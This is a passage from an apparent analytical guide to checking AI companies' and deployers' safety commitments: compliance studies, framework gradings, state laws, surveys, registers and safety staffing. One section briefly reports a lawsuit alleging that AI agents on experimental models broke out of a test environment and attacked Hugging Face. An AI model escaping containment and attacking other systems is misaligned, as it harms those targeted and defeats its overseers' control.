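| Indicator | Companies that passed | How the researchers decided |
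|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | The company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority; only Google and Inflection did |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 of 16 | Adobe's research on fairness did not count |
| Advance privacy | 10 of 16 | Amazon passed for published research on topics such as private text generation |
| Protect children | 11 of 16 | Meta passed for working with child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse |

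A single score for the whole commitment would have hidden the difference between two companies and twelve. The decision on Meta also shows that the scoring was generous, since companies received credit for a helpful step even when their other conduct worked against it. The original sentence contains a fifth aim, to "proactively manage the risks of AI," which has no indicator, and it is hard to imagine a document that would prove a company had failed to do that.

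Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53 percent in the full paper and 52 percent in the conference abstract.

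The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. If each said yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, they would have agreed on roughly half the decisions by chance, so they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The discussions will have corrected some errors, but a difference of a few points between two companies' scores still means little.

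The paper's average score for protecting model weights is 17 percent in the abstract but 23 percent in the results. The abstract also reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir, a data analytics company, among the zeros, while the score table gives it full marks. Without Palantir's points, the average is exactly 17 percent. On either figure, this commitment has the least public evidence behind it.

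The highest average, 92 percent, is for marking AI-generated content, but many companies received points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those indicators its score would fall from 80 to 77 percent. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment.

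These figures measure documented conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence in a company's publications, so a company that does the work without writing about it scores the same as one that does nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They also have a good reason to say little about the security of model weights, because describing their defenses in detail could help a thief. Wang, Huang and colleagues reply that for every indicator of weight security, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably say more without harm.

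Each score is therefore a minimum, assuming that what the companies wrote about themselves is true. Public documents support 4 of Apple's 30 indicators, so its true score could be anywhere from 13 to 100 percent, while OpenAI's is between 83 and 100 percent. Readers can learn much more from this study about whether OpenAI kept its promises than about whether Apple did. The ranking of the companies in between may partly reflect which ones employ more people to write reports.

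The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed two months later. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case companies mostly promised the White House what they were already doing.

Some companies also claim to have met a commitment when the evidence they cite doesn't match it. Salesforce cited its rewards for reported bugs as evidence that it encourages outsiders to find flaws, but it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic made checking easier by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them. The page is still the company's own account, but observers can use it to work out where to look for evidence.

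### Grading the promises themselves

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider."

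The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. They look low partly because SaferAI set a standard that other industries took decades to reach. It is better to compare them with the score a company would get if it adopted the best promise any AI company has already made on each criterion, which is 54 percent, three times the median.

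The gap was widest in governance, where the companies' best promises combined scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. For example, G42, an Emirati company, had committed to annual external audits, and Anthropic had committed to protecting employees who report violations of its policy. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. A company that calls such promises impractical has to explain why another company could make them. One possible explanation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

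A high score for a safety framework is no evidence that the company keeps its word. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company could also earn credit for defining a danger threshold clearly even if it set the threshold far too high. Meta's framework had firmer wording than Google DeepMind's on several criteria. This is partly why Meta finished a point ahead in SaferAI's assessment, despite finishing behind Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index, which also counts other evidence.

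Eight companies appear in both studies, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that companies that promise more also do more, because both teams worked from documents the companies had written. A company with a large policy staff would do well in both studies even if its engineers ignored everything that staff produced.

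The most useful part of SaferAI's work for an observer is its comparison of dated versions. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the assessment:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| xAI: outside tests of its safeguards | Committed to them | No commitment |
| Google DeepMind: revising the argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
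| Google DeepMind: threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |

Each later version is harder to break than the earlier one. Someone who read only the current version would find nothing wrong and could conclude that the company had always kept its promises. The revisions don't prove that either company became less careful, since a company can improve its practice while simplifying its public documents. But neither clearly justified the changes, so an outsider can't tell whether the company was correcting its policy or retreating from it. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

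### A code that nobody has used yet

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models and asked the public to comment. The company intends the code to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

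Nearly every field of the procedure needs work. The actor in a rule such as "the model must accept shutdown" is software, which can't make a promise, so an observer has to work out what the company is promising. Microsoft might mean that it will train its models toward this behavior, test for it, or withhold any model that fails the test. The last promise would be the hardest to keep, and a reader who takes the rule as a guarantee is assuming without evidence that Microsoft has made it.

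Most of the code should be rated "not yet due" until Microsoft adopts a final version. It would be premature to credit the company with controllable models, or to accuse it of hypocrisy because a current model resists instructions. But the delay gives outsiders a rare opportunity to test Microsoft's models now, repeat the same tests on its models from 2027 onward, and run them on rivals' models over the same period. If Microsoft's models already accept shutdown in nearly every trial, the same result in 2027 will not be evidence that the code had any effect.

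Even a real improvement would not show that the code caused it. The code might have led Microsoft to change its training, or Microsoft might have copied a method that every developer had adopted by then. Records of how engineers used the code would help to settle this, such as a record of the company postponing a launch because a model violated the code.

### Comparing privacy policies with what apps send

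Privacy researchers can check a company's statements against evidence they collect themselves. For example, a phone app's privacy policy describes which data the app collects and who receives it. Researchers can install the app on a test phone, use it, record what it transmits, and compare that with the policy.

Benjamin Andow and colleagues automated this comparison in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020). Their software, PoliCheck, extracts from a policy who may receive which kind of data, then checks whether each sensitive transmission has a matching statement. In up to 42.4 percent of the 13,796 Android apps they tested, the policy omitted or misdescribed at least one transmission. Checking only the kind of data and not the recipient, which is the same mistake as leaving the actor field empty, would have wrongly cleared up to 38.4 percent of the apps, because a policy that says "we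 collect your location" does not disclose that an advertising company gets it too.

A test phone records only what the app sends during the test. If it records a transmission that the policy omits, the policy is wrong, but that doesn't show that anyone lied, because the transmission may come from another company's code that the app's developer never examined.

For AI companies, the nearest equivalent to network traffic is any evidence that a company's conduct leaves in places it doesn't control. Release dates are public, so an observer can check whether a company published a safety report at launch, as it promised. Anyone with access to a model can send it thousands of requests and compare its replies with the developer's published rules, though the developer may alter the model under the same name during the test. Website owners can search their server logs for visits from a developer's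 data-collecting software after the developer has promised to keep it off their sites.

Outsiders can't check many important safety promises. They can't see how a developer guards its model weights, what it does with a model before release, or whether a bad test result led to any change. Checking these promises requires someone to inspect records inside the company. For example, an auditor could choose a random sample of releases, without the company's involvement, and read the test results, the approvals and their dates.

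Companies that deploy AI are often easier to check than companies that build it. Suppose an insurer promises that a doctor reviews every claim its AI system recommends refusing. Its software will have recorded when the doctor opened each file and when the refusal went out. If the typical interval is four seconds, the insurer has technically kept its promise, but its customers would not consider that a review. A regulator could already ask for those times without understanding how the model works.

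### When the law holds companies to their words

The White House commitments carried no penalty for companies that ignored them. Since then, several governments have attached legal consequences to what developers say. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws.

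| Law | What it does to a company's statements | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and can pay up to $1 million for violating it | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | From January 2027 |
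| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must undergo independent audits every year | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | For developers that choose to sign |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies may not mislead consumers about things that matter to their decisions | Any company that the commission oversees |

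The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details about the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 comes closest to treating a safety framework as a contract with the public. It forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That rule would have required an explanation for changes such as xAI's and Google DeepMind's, which both predate the law. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as violating a framework. If the text says the company "may" call in outside testers, a court will struggle to find a violation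 when the company doesn't call them in.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage severe risks. Signing the voluntary EU Code of Practice is one way to demonstrate compliance, and developers that refuse to sign must satisfy the regulator another way. Refusal alone therefore doesn't show that a developer rejects the duty to manage these risks.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company's claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. It has used this power against broken privacy promises since 1998, when it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used its members' data. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook agreed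 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. A claim must be definite enough to mislead someone, so "safety is in our DNA" would probably pass as ordinary boasting, while "independent experts test every model before release" could be proved false.

Once these laws require every large developer to publish a framework, having one is no longer a sign of commitment. But a firm promise inside the framework becomes more informative, because a company that doesn't intend to keep it now has a reason to leave it out. Statements in stock-market filings are more informative for the same reason, since they can expose a company to claims from its investors.

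A first major test began in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs of the escape for weeks and of failing to follow its own internal policies. Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

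The complaint's title page cites the state's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the newer SB 53. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, regards that as a mistake. So a broad law against misleading the public covered statements that the specialized law did not.

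The accusations remain unproved, but they fit the procedure well. The state has to establish what OpenAI said about monitoring its tests, which tests it meant, and what monitoring took place on the relevant days. Outsiders could not have worked out the last of these from OpenAI's publications. A court can order the company to produce the records, although the state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

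### Teaching companies to promise less

Holding companies to their word can discourage them from making commitments. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. Public criticism has a similar effect, because a developer that publishes a detailed framework gives its critics far more to check than a competitor that publishes two vague pages. Rules against deception make this worse, since they penalize companies for claiming to do more than they do, but not for doing little and admitting it.

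The revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind look like examples, but both came before California enacted SB 53, so they are poor evidence about legal liability. The companies may have been anticipating the law, reacting to critics, or keeping their options open for other reasons. Nobody has yet compared many frameworks from before and after the law took effect, using companies it doesn't cover as a control group.

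Stelling and colleagues answer that the risk of liability is part of what makes a framework useful, because a framework is meant to hold a company accountable. A promise that a company withdraws as soon as someone might enforce it was not worth much to begin with, and the public is better off knowing. This argument is persuasive for promises the company never meant to keep, but less so for sincere ones. A safety team can cite a public promise when it argues internally over a launch date, and it loses that support if the lawyers delete the promise, even though nobody outside the company would have sued over it.

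A better remedy is to discourage vagueness too. Legislators can prescribe what a framework must contain, as the EU code does, so that a company can't leave out the difficult parts. Observers can give "may" less credit than "will," as SaferAI does, and publish both versions side by side when a company replaces one with the other. Auditors can examine what a company does whether or not it has promised anything, which removes most of the advantage of silence. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028. Until then, a company there that promises little will still risk less than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short.

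## Reading surveys of organizations that deploy AI

Most organizations that deploy AI have never published a safety framework, so an outsider has no promises to split into fields. Most of the evidence about them comes from surveys in which a single manager answers for the whole organization. The questions usually concern policies and controls, which are working safeguards such as a test every new system must pass before staff use it. Even answers to purely factual questions are the organization's account of itself, so an observer should treat them as stated commitment.

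### How survey answers go wrong

The manager who answers a survey about AI safeguards is often responsible for them, so saying that one is missing can feel like admitting to poor work. Anonymity removes the risk of exposure, but managers may still overstate their safeguards because people like to think well of their own department.

Suppose 30 percent of companies have a certain control and say so, while 40 percent of the others claim it too. The false claims add 28 percentage points (40 percent of 70), so the survey shows 58 percent. Almost half of the companies that report the control don't have it. The general formula is:

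reported share = true share + false-claim rate × (1 − true share)

A reader who knew the false-claim rate could calculate the true share, but surveys seldom measure that rate. If only 20 percent of the companies without the control claimed to have it, the same survey result of 58 percent would imply a true share of about 48 percent.

A low response rate can make a result even less reliable. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 companies about the control and 200 answer, of which 140, or 70 percent, report having it. If none of the 800 that didn't answer has the control, the true share is 14 percent, and if they all do, it is 94 percent. The margin of error usually reported with such a result, about six points for 200 answers, accounts only for chance in random sampling, not for the companies that didn't answer. A bigger survey wouldn't narrow the range if 2,000 of 10,000 companies answered and 70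 percent of them again reported the control.

Neither extreme is likely, but the true share is probably below 70 percent, because a company without safeguards has an obvious reason to ignore a questionnaire about them. The range also assumes that every respondent was truthful. If 40 percent of the companies without the control falsely claimed to have it, as in the earlier example, only 100 of the 200 respondents really have it, and the range becomes 10 to 90 percent.

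Even an honest manager may not know the answer to a survey question. A head of compliance knows that a policy exists but may not know whether the product teams follow it, and an engineer on one of those teams may know only what that team does. One person's answer is therefore an unreliable measure of a large company, so the attenuation formula applies to surveys like these.

The wording of a survey question can also hide differences between companies. A company can truthfully answer that it has a "responsible AI policy" whether that policy is two sentences telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot or a procedure that lets a review board cancel a project.

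Many of these surveys also come from consulting firms that sell help with AI governance. These firms have a reason to ask about problems they can solve and to put the most worrying gaps at the top of the summary, though their numbers may still be accurate.

### The AI Index survey

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, includes a survey of organizations that it ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. It was the second such survey, which allows a comparison between years:

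| What respondents reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| At least one AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| Actively reducing the risk of inaccurate output | 55% | 71% |
| Actively reducing risks to equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
| Obstacle: gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Obstacle: limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Obstacle: uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
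| Obstacle: technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Obstacle: lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organizations answered its latest survey between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in them, so many were assessing their own work. No Chinese organizations took part. Stanford labels the results 2025 and McKinsey labels them 2026, so a reader could mistake one survey for two.

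Neither account gives a response rate or includes the questionnaire. The appendix to Stanford HAI's report explains how its researchers counted conference papers for the same chapter, but not how the surveyed organizations were chosen. The appendix does give the dates, number of participants (1,993) and weighting method for a different McKinsey survey, on corporate use of AI.

The missing questionnaire matters most for the policy figure. Judging by the published chart, the survey had no direct question about whether an organization had a policy. The chart shows the *impact* of responsible AI (RAI) policies, and "have not implemented RAI policies" is one option listed with effects such as increased customer trust and faster time to market. The percentages cover only respondents who selected at least one option. Managers whose companies had no policy might well have skipped a question about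 its effects, which would make the 11 percent figure too low.

The fall from 24 to 11 percent probably reflects some real adoption, but greater reluctance to admit having no policy could also explain it. If 30 percent of organizations lacked a policy in both years, 20 percent of them would have had to hide it in the first year and 63 percent in the second. Such a large change within a year is hard to believe, though a smaller one could explain part of the fall. The new policies also did not lead to more work on every risk, since the share of organizations actively reducing risks to fairness fell by seven points.

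The incident figures have a different weakness. The survey used a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which covers harm to people's health, property or communities, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of rights. A chatbot misquoting a refund policy might not count. An organization that doesn't monitor its systems will also report few incidents, so a low number can indicate either safety or neglect.

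Stanford HAI also reports that organizations have become less satisfied with how they handle incidents, with the share rating their response "excellent" falling from 28 to 18 percent. Only organizations that had an incident answered this question, and the latest percentages are all consistent with a group of 38. In a group that size, 18 percent is seven organizations and 28 percent would be about eleven, and a difference of four organizations is weak evidence of a trend.

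Respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile. A quarter said their policies had reduced incidents, but only 8 percent reported having any in either year. Some may have been thinking of incidents long before the survey, or of minor errors that didn't meet the definition of an incident. Others may have credited their policies with an improvement they never measured.

Respondents' answers about obstacles are easier to believe when they are awkward to give. Blaming a lack of training offends nobody and supports a request for more budget, while blaming the company's executives is riskier, so the 14 percent figure for that answer may understate the problem. Consultants also sell training, which gives them a reason to emphasize the lack of it.

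McKinsey adds that organizations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI report more mature practices and larger financial benefits from AI, and concludes that such investment creates value. But the largest companies are the most likely to spend that much, and they may have better practices and higher returns for other reasons. Stanford's summary also needs checking against its charts. It says that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%," but the charts show that the share of organizations giving such roles primary responsibility rose from 14 to 17 percent.

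PwC (2025) reported more progress than McKinsey. Of the 310 US business leaders it surveyed, 61 percent placed their organizations in one of the top two stages, in which responsible AI is "actively integrated" into operations and decisions. In McKinsey's survey, only about 30 percent reached level three of four for strategy or governance, the level at which all necessary practices are in place. A company still integrating its practices could plausibly fall in PwC's upper group and McKinsey's lower one, so the wording of the scales may account for much of the difference.

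Surveying several groups of people helps only if they are describing the same thing. In the fall of 2025, the nonprofit JUST Capital (2025) surveyed 111 corporate executives, 98 investors and analysts, and more than 2,000 US adults. It matched the public sample to the population, but found the executives through Gerson Lehrman Group, a firm that connects clients with experts. If the executives were more confident than the public, they could have known more, they could have been flattering themselves, or unusually confident executives could have agreed to take part. To find out whether managers exaggerate, researchers would have to ask employees of the same companies the same questions.

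### What New York City employers posted

A New York City law lets outsiders look for documents instead of relying on managers' answers. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor check the software every year for differences by sex and race. They must post the results and tell applicants that they use it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in the fall of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and job pages as a determined applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Eleven employers had posted both.

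These numbers don't show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. It applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgment. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

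- The employer doesn't use such software.
- It uses the software but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its use.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping it private.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

Some of these are violations and others are exemptions, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." They can count the employers that complied, but they can't calculate a violation rate because they don't know how many employers the law covered.

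An audit may be missing because the law changed the employer's conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

That reply came from a follow-up survey that only 26 employers answered. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them, a convenient answer that outsiders can't check. But when asked, two employers supplied audits that the students' search had missed. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant workers may behave differently.

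The published audits are probably more favorable than the unpublished ones. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under federal rules, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began, one employer had removed an audit with two ratios below 0.8.

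An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The researchers calculate that the fine for not posting an audit is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on the audit could cost far more.

### Checking the agency that checks employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors who examined the same companies identified at least 17 potential violations.

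All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison can't show how employers without a public audit behave. It does show that a clean report from an inspector is only as reliable as the inspection, since the department had not used its own formal procedure for investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied mostly on complaints, but three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But few complaints could have reached it even if violations were common, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence that violations were rare.

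Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state auditors concluded that the law allowed such investigations but the department rarely conducted them. The department has since accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly, but refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

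### Registers of government algorithms

Governments also deploy AI, and some publish inventories of their systems. An outsider can check whether an inventory is complete by comparing it with other evidence of systems in use. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) did this for New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public, and together they listed 19 programs.

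The news outlet found several omissions:

| Known use of AI | In the inventory? |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition at the Department of Motor Vehicles, in use since 2010 | No, although two other tools from the department appear |
| The threat-monitoring service Dataminr at the state's homeland security agency | Yes |
| Dataminr at the State Police | No, and the State Police do not appear at all |
| Chatbots in at least seven county social services departments | No |

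The Dataminr entries are the most informative because one agency reported the product and the State Police left it out. But the omission doesn't prove that the State Police hid it. Agencies could ask the state to withhold entries for privacy or safety, and nobody would say whether the State Police had done so. The rules also gave agencies some discretion over which uses counted as affecting the public. The state's technology office had not independently checked the entries, and its director guessed that the list was shorter than it should be.

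New York City has a similar problem. In City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the state Comptroller reports that the city still has no complete inventory of AI tools and relies on agencies to declare their own. California's agencies reported no high-risk use of AI in 2025, despite public controversies over several of their programs.

GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the 2022 AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the federal inventory contained 3,611 active or planned uses, 70 percent more than the last one under President Biden. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, so the total can't show how fast the government's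 use of AI is growing.

The British government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records of all "identified" algorithmic tools in its departments that fell within the scope of its register. It kept that promise, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. But the word "identified" limits the claim, because the government could keep its promise without publishing records of tools that no department had identified. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* reports that high-risk systems known to British civil society groups are still missing from the register.

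In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register and argue that a register is not a neutral record of what a government does. Its designers decide what officials will have to answer for when they define what counts as a system. A company that compiles its own inventory makes the same choice, usually without disclosing it.

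### Asking better questions

Survey designers can make exaggeration harder by asking about particular events and documents:

| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you have a responsible AI policy? | When did the policy last stop or change a project, and what happened? |
| Do you test AI systems before using them? | Can you send the test report for the system you introduced most recently? |
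| Do employees review the AI's recommendations? | How many of the last 100 recommendations did employees reject? |
| Are you prepared for an AI incident? | Who noticed the last incident, and when did the affected customers hear about it? |

A manager can describe a policy from memory, or describe what they hope it is, but must invent details to describe an event that never took place. Asking for the *last* event also stops the manager from choosing the most flattering one. Documents are even harder to fake, especially if they carry dates and names, but some companies will have legitimate reasons to keep them confidential. Researchers should count those companies separately from the ones that have no documents to send.

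Researchers should also question several people in each organization, such as the head of compliance, a product manager and an employee who uses the system every day. If the head of compliance describes a review board that the other two have never heard of, the board probably has little influence on daily work. Averaging their answers into a single score would hide this disagreement, so researchers should publish it.

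Researchers can use a coin flip to protect managers who answer embarrassing questions, such as whether their company has ever used an AI system without the review its own policy requires. Each manager flips a coin privately, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin, but about half of the managers will get heads. If 65 percent say "yes," about 15 of those points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of companies have skipped a review.

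This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the 30 percent could be off by about 13 points in either direction, twice as much as with a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. The method is useless if the manager doesn't know whether the company skipped a review. It also can't identify which companies did, so it suits a study of an industry better than an investigation of one firm.

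Checking a random subsample is more expensive but directly tests whether the claims are true. In the earlier survey, where 140 of 200 respondents reported a control, researchers could ask 40 of the 140, chosen at random, to demonstrate it. If 24 can, about 60 percent of the claims are true, so about 84 companies would have the control, or 42 percent of respondents instead of 70 percent. Researchers should announce the possible check before anyone answers, since people exaggerate less when they may be asked for proof.

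Researchers could follow up separately with the 800 companies that never replied, choosing 80 at random and calling until all have answered and demonstrated what they claim. If 16 of the 80 have the control, about 160 of the 800 probably do. Adding the 84 from the companies that did reply gives 244 out of 1,000, so the best estimate is about 24 percent, compared with the original survey's 70 percent.

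### What to request from a deployer

Four kinds of records reveal more about a deployer than its questionnaire answers, and an investor, regulator or large customer can often insist on seeing them.

An organization first needs a complete inventory of its AI systems, because it can't supervise systems it doesn't know it has. An auditor can estimate how complete the inventory is by comparing it with an independent source, such as supplier invoices. Suppose the inventory lists 40 systems and the invoices show 30, with 18 on both lists. The inventory then covers 60 percent of the invoiced systems (18 of 30). If it covers other systems equally well, the organization has about 67 systems (40 divided by 0.6). The real number is probably higher, because free tools that employees adopt on their own tend to be missing from both lists.

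The auditor can then ask which projects the organization stopped or changed after a safety review. If 60 projects passed through review and none changed, the reviewers may lack authority, or the teams may have fixed the problems beforehand. Early drafts of the proposals would help show which explanation is right. A company can inflate the number of stopped projects by crediting the review board with cancelling ones that had already failed commercially, so the record should include the date and reason for each decision.

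Logs of human overrides show how often employees reject an AI system's recommendations. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that employees approve recommendations without checking them, so the auditor needs to know how often the system is wrong. Suppose it makes 10,000 recommendations, and an independent check of a random sample suggests that 4 percent, or 400, are mistaken. If employees overrode only 50, they missed at least 350 of the mistakes. The deployer can also run a test that can't harm customers, in which it inserts a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many employees catch.

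Finally, a deployer's contracts show how much it will be able to find out when something goes wrong. Most employers covered by the New York City law lease their hiring software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the data and inner workings needed for a thorough audit. US agencies have the same difficulty. In Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems*, a person involved in one agency's inventory says of its vendors that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing."

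A careful deployer will want the vendor to report incidents within a fixed number of hours, announce changes to the model in advance, and provide the logs an investigator would need. It will also want the right to suspend the system without paying a penalty. A large bank that signs a contract without any of these terms has probably given them little priority, since it had the bargaining power to ask for them. A small clinic may have asked for all of them and still received the vendor's standard contract, so an observer should also request the emails from the negotiation.

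## Measuring the money, computing power and staff given to safety

A developer can use a computer chip to test a model for dangerous abilities or to train a more capable one, but it can't do both at once. It faces the same choice with its money and its researchers' time. The share of a scarce resource that goes to safety is therefore the simplest measure of revealed commitment:

safety's share = resources used for safety work / total resources

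Both parts of the fraction leave room for judgment, so a company and its critics can reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

### One company, several shares

Suppose a developer grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 in two years, while its safety research staff grows from 100 to 150. The company can truthfully announce that its safety staff has grown by half, and a critic can truthfully reply that safety's share of the staff has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. Safety research accounts for only 50 of the 2,000 added positions, or 2.5 percent.

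The marginal share of 2.5 percent is a better guide to what the current managers want than the average share of 5 percent, because it reflects only the latest staffing decisions rather than every one since the company began. It can still mislead when people leave. A company that hired 120 safety researchers and lost 70 would also show a gain of 50, although its managers had tried much harder to staff the team. An observer should ask for separate figures on hires and departures.

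A falling average share doesn't prove that safety has become less important to the company. Some safety work doesn't grow with the staff, since a model needs the same tests for help with biological weapons whether 100 people sell it or 1,000. A simple formula allows for this:

safety staff = fixed core + marginal share × (total staff − fixed core)

With a fixed core of 77 people and a marginal share of 2.5 percent, the formula gives 100 safety staff when the company has 1,000 employees and 150 when it has 3,000. The company may therefore have followed the same rule all along. But a company that offers this defense should identify the work that doesn't need to grow, because more capable models and more customers usually bring new dangers to study.

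The answer also depends on which jobs count as safety work. Suppose the company's security staff grew from 60 to 300 over the same two years, and its content moderators, who review and remove harmful material, from 40 to 450.

| Who counts as safety staff | Before | After | Share of the 2,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 100 (10%) | 150 (5%) | 2.5% |
| Safety researchers and security staff | 160 (16%) | 450 (15%) | 14.5% |
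| Safety researchers, security staff and moderators | 200 (20%) | 900 (30%) | 35% |

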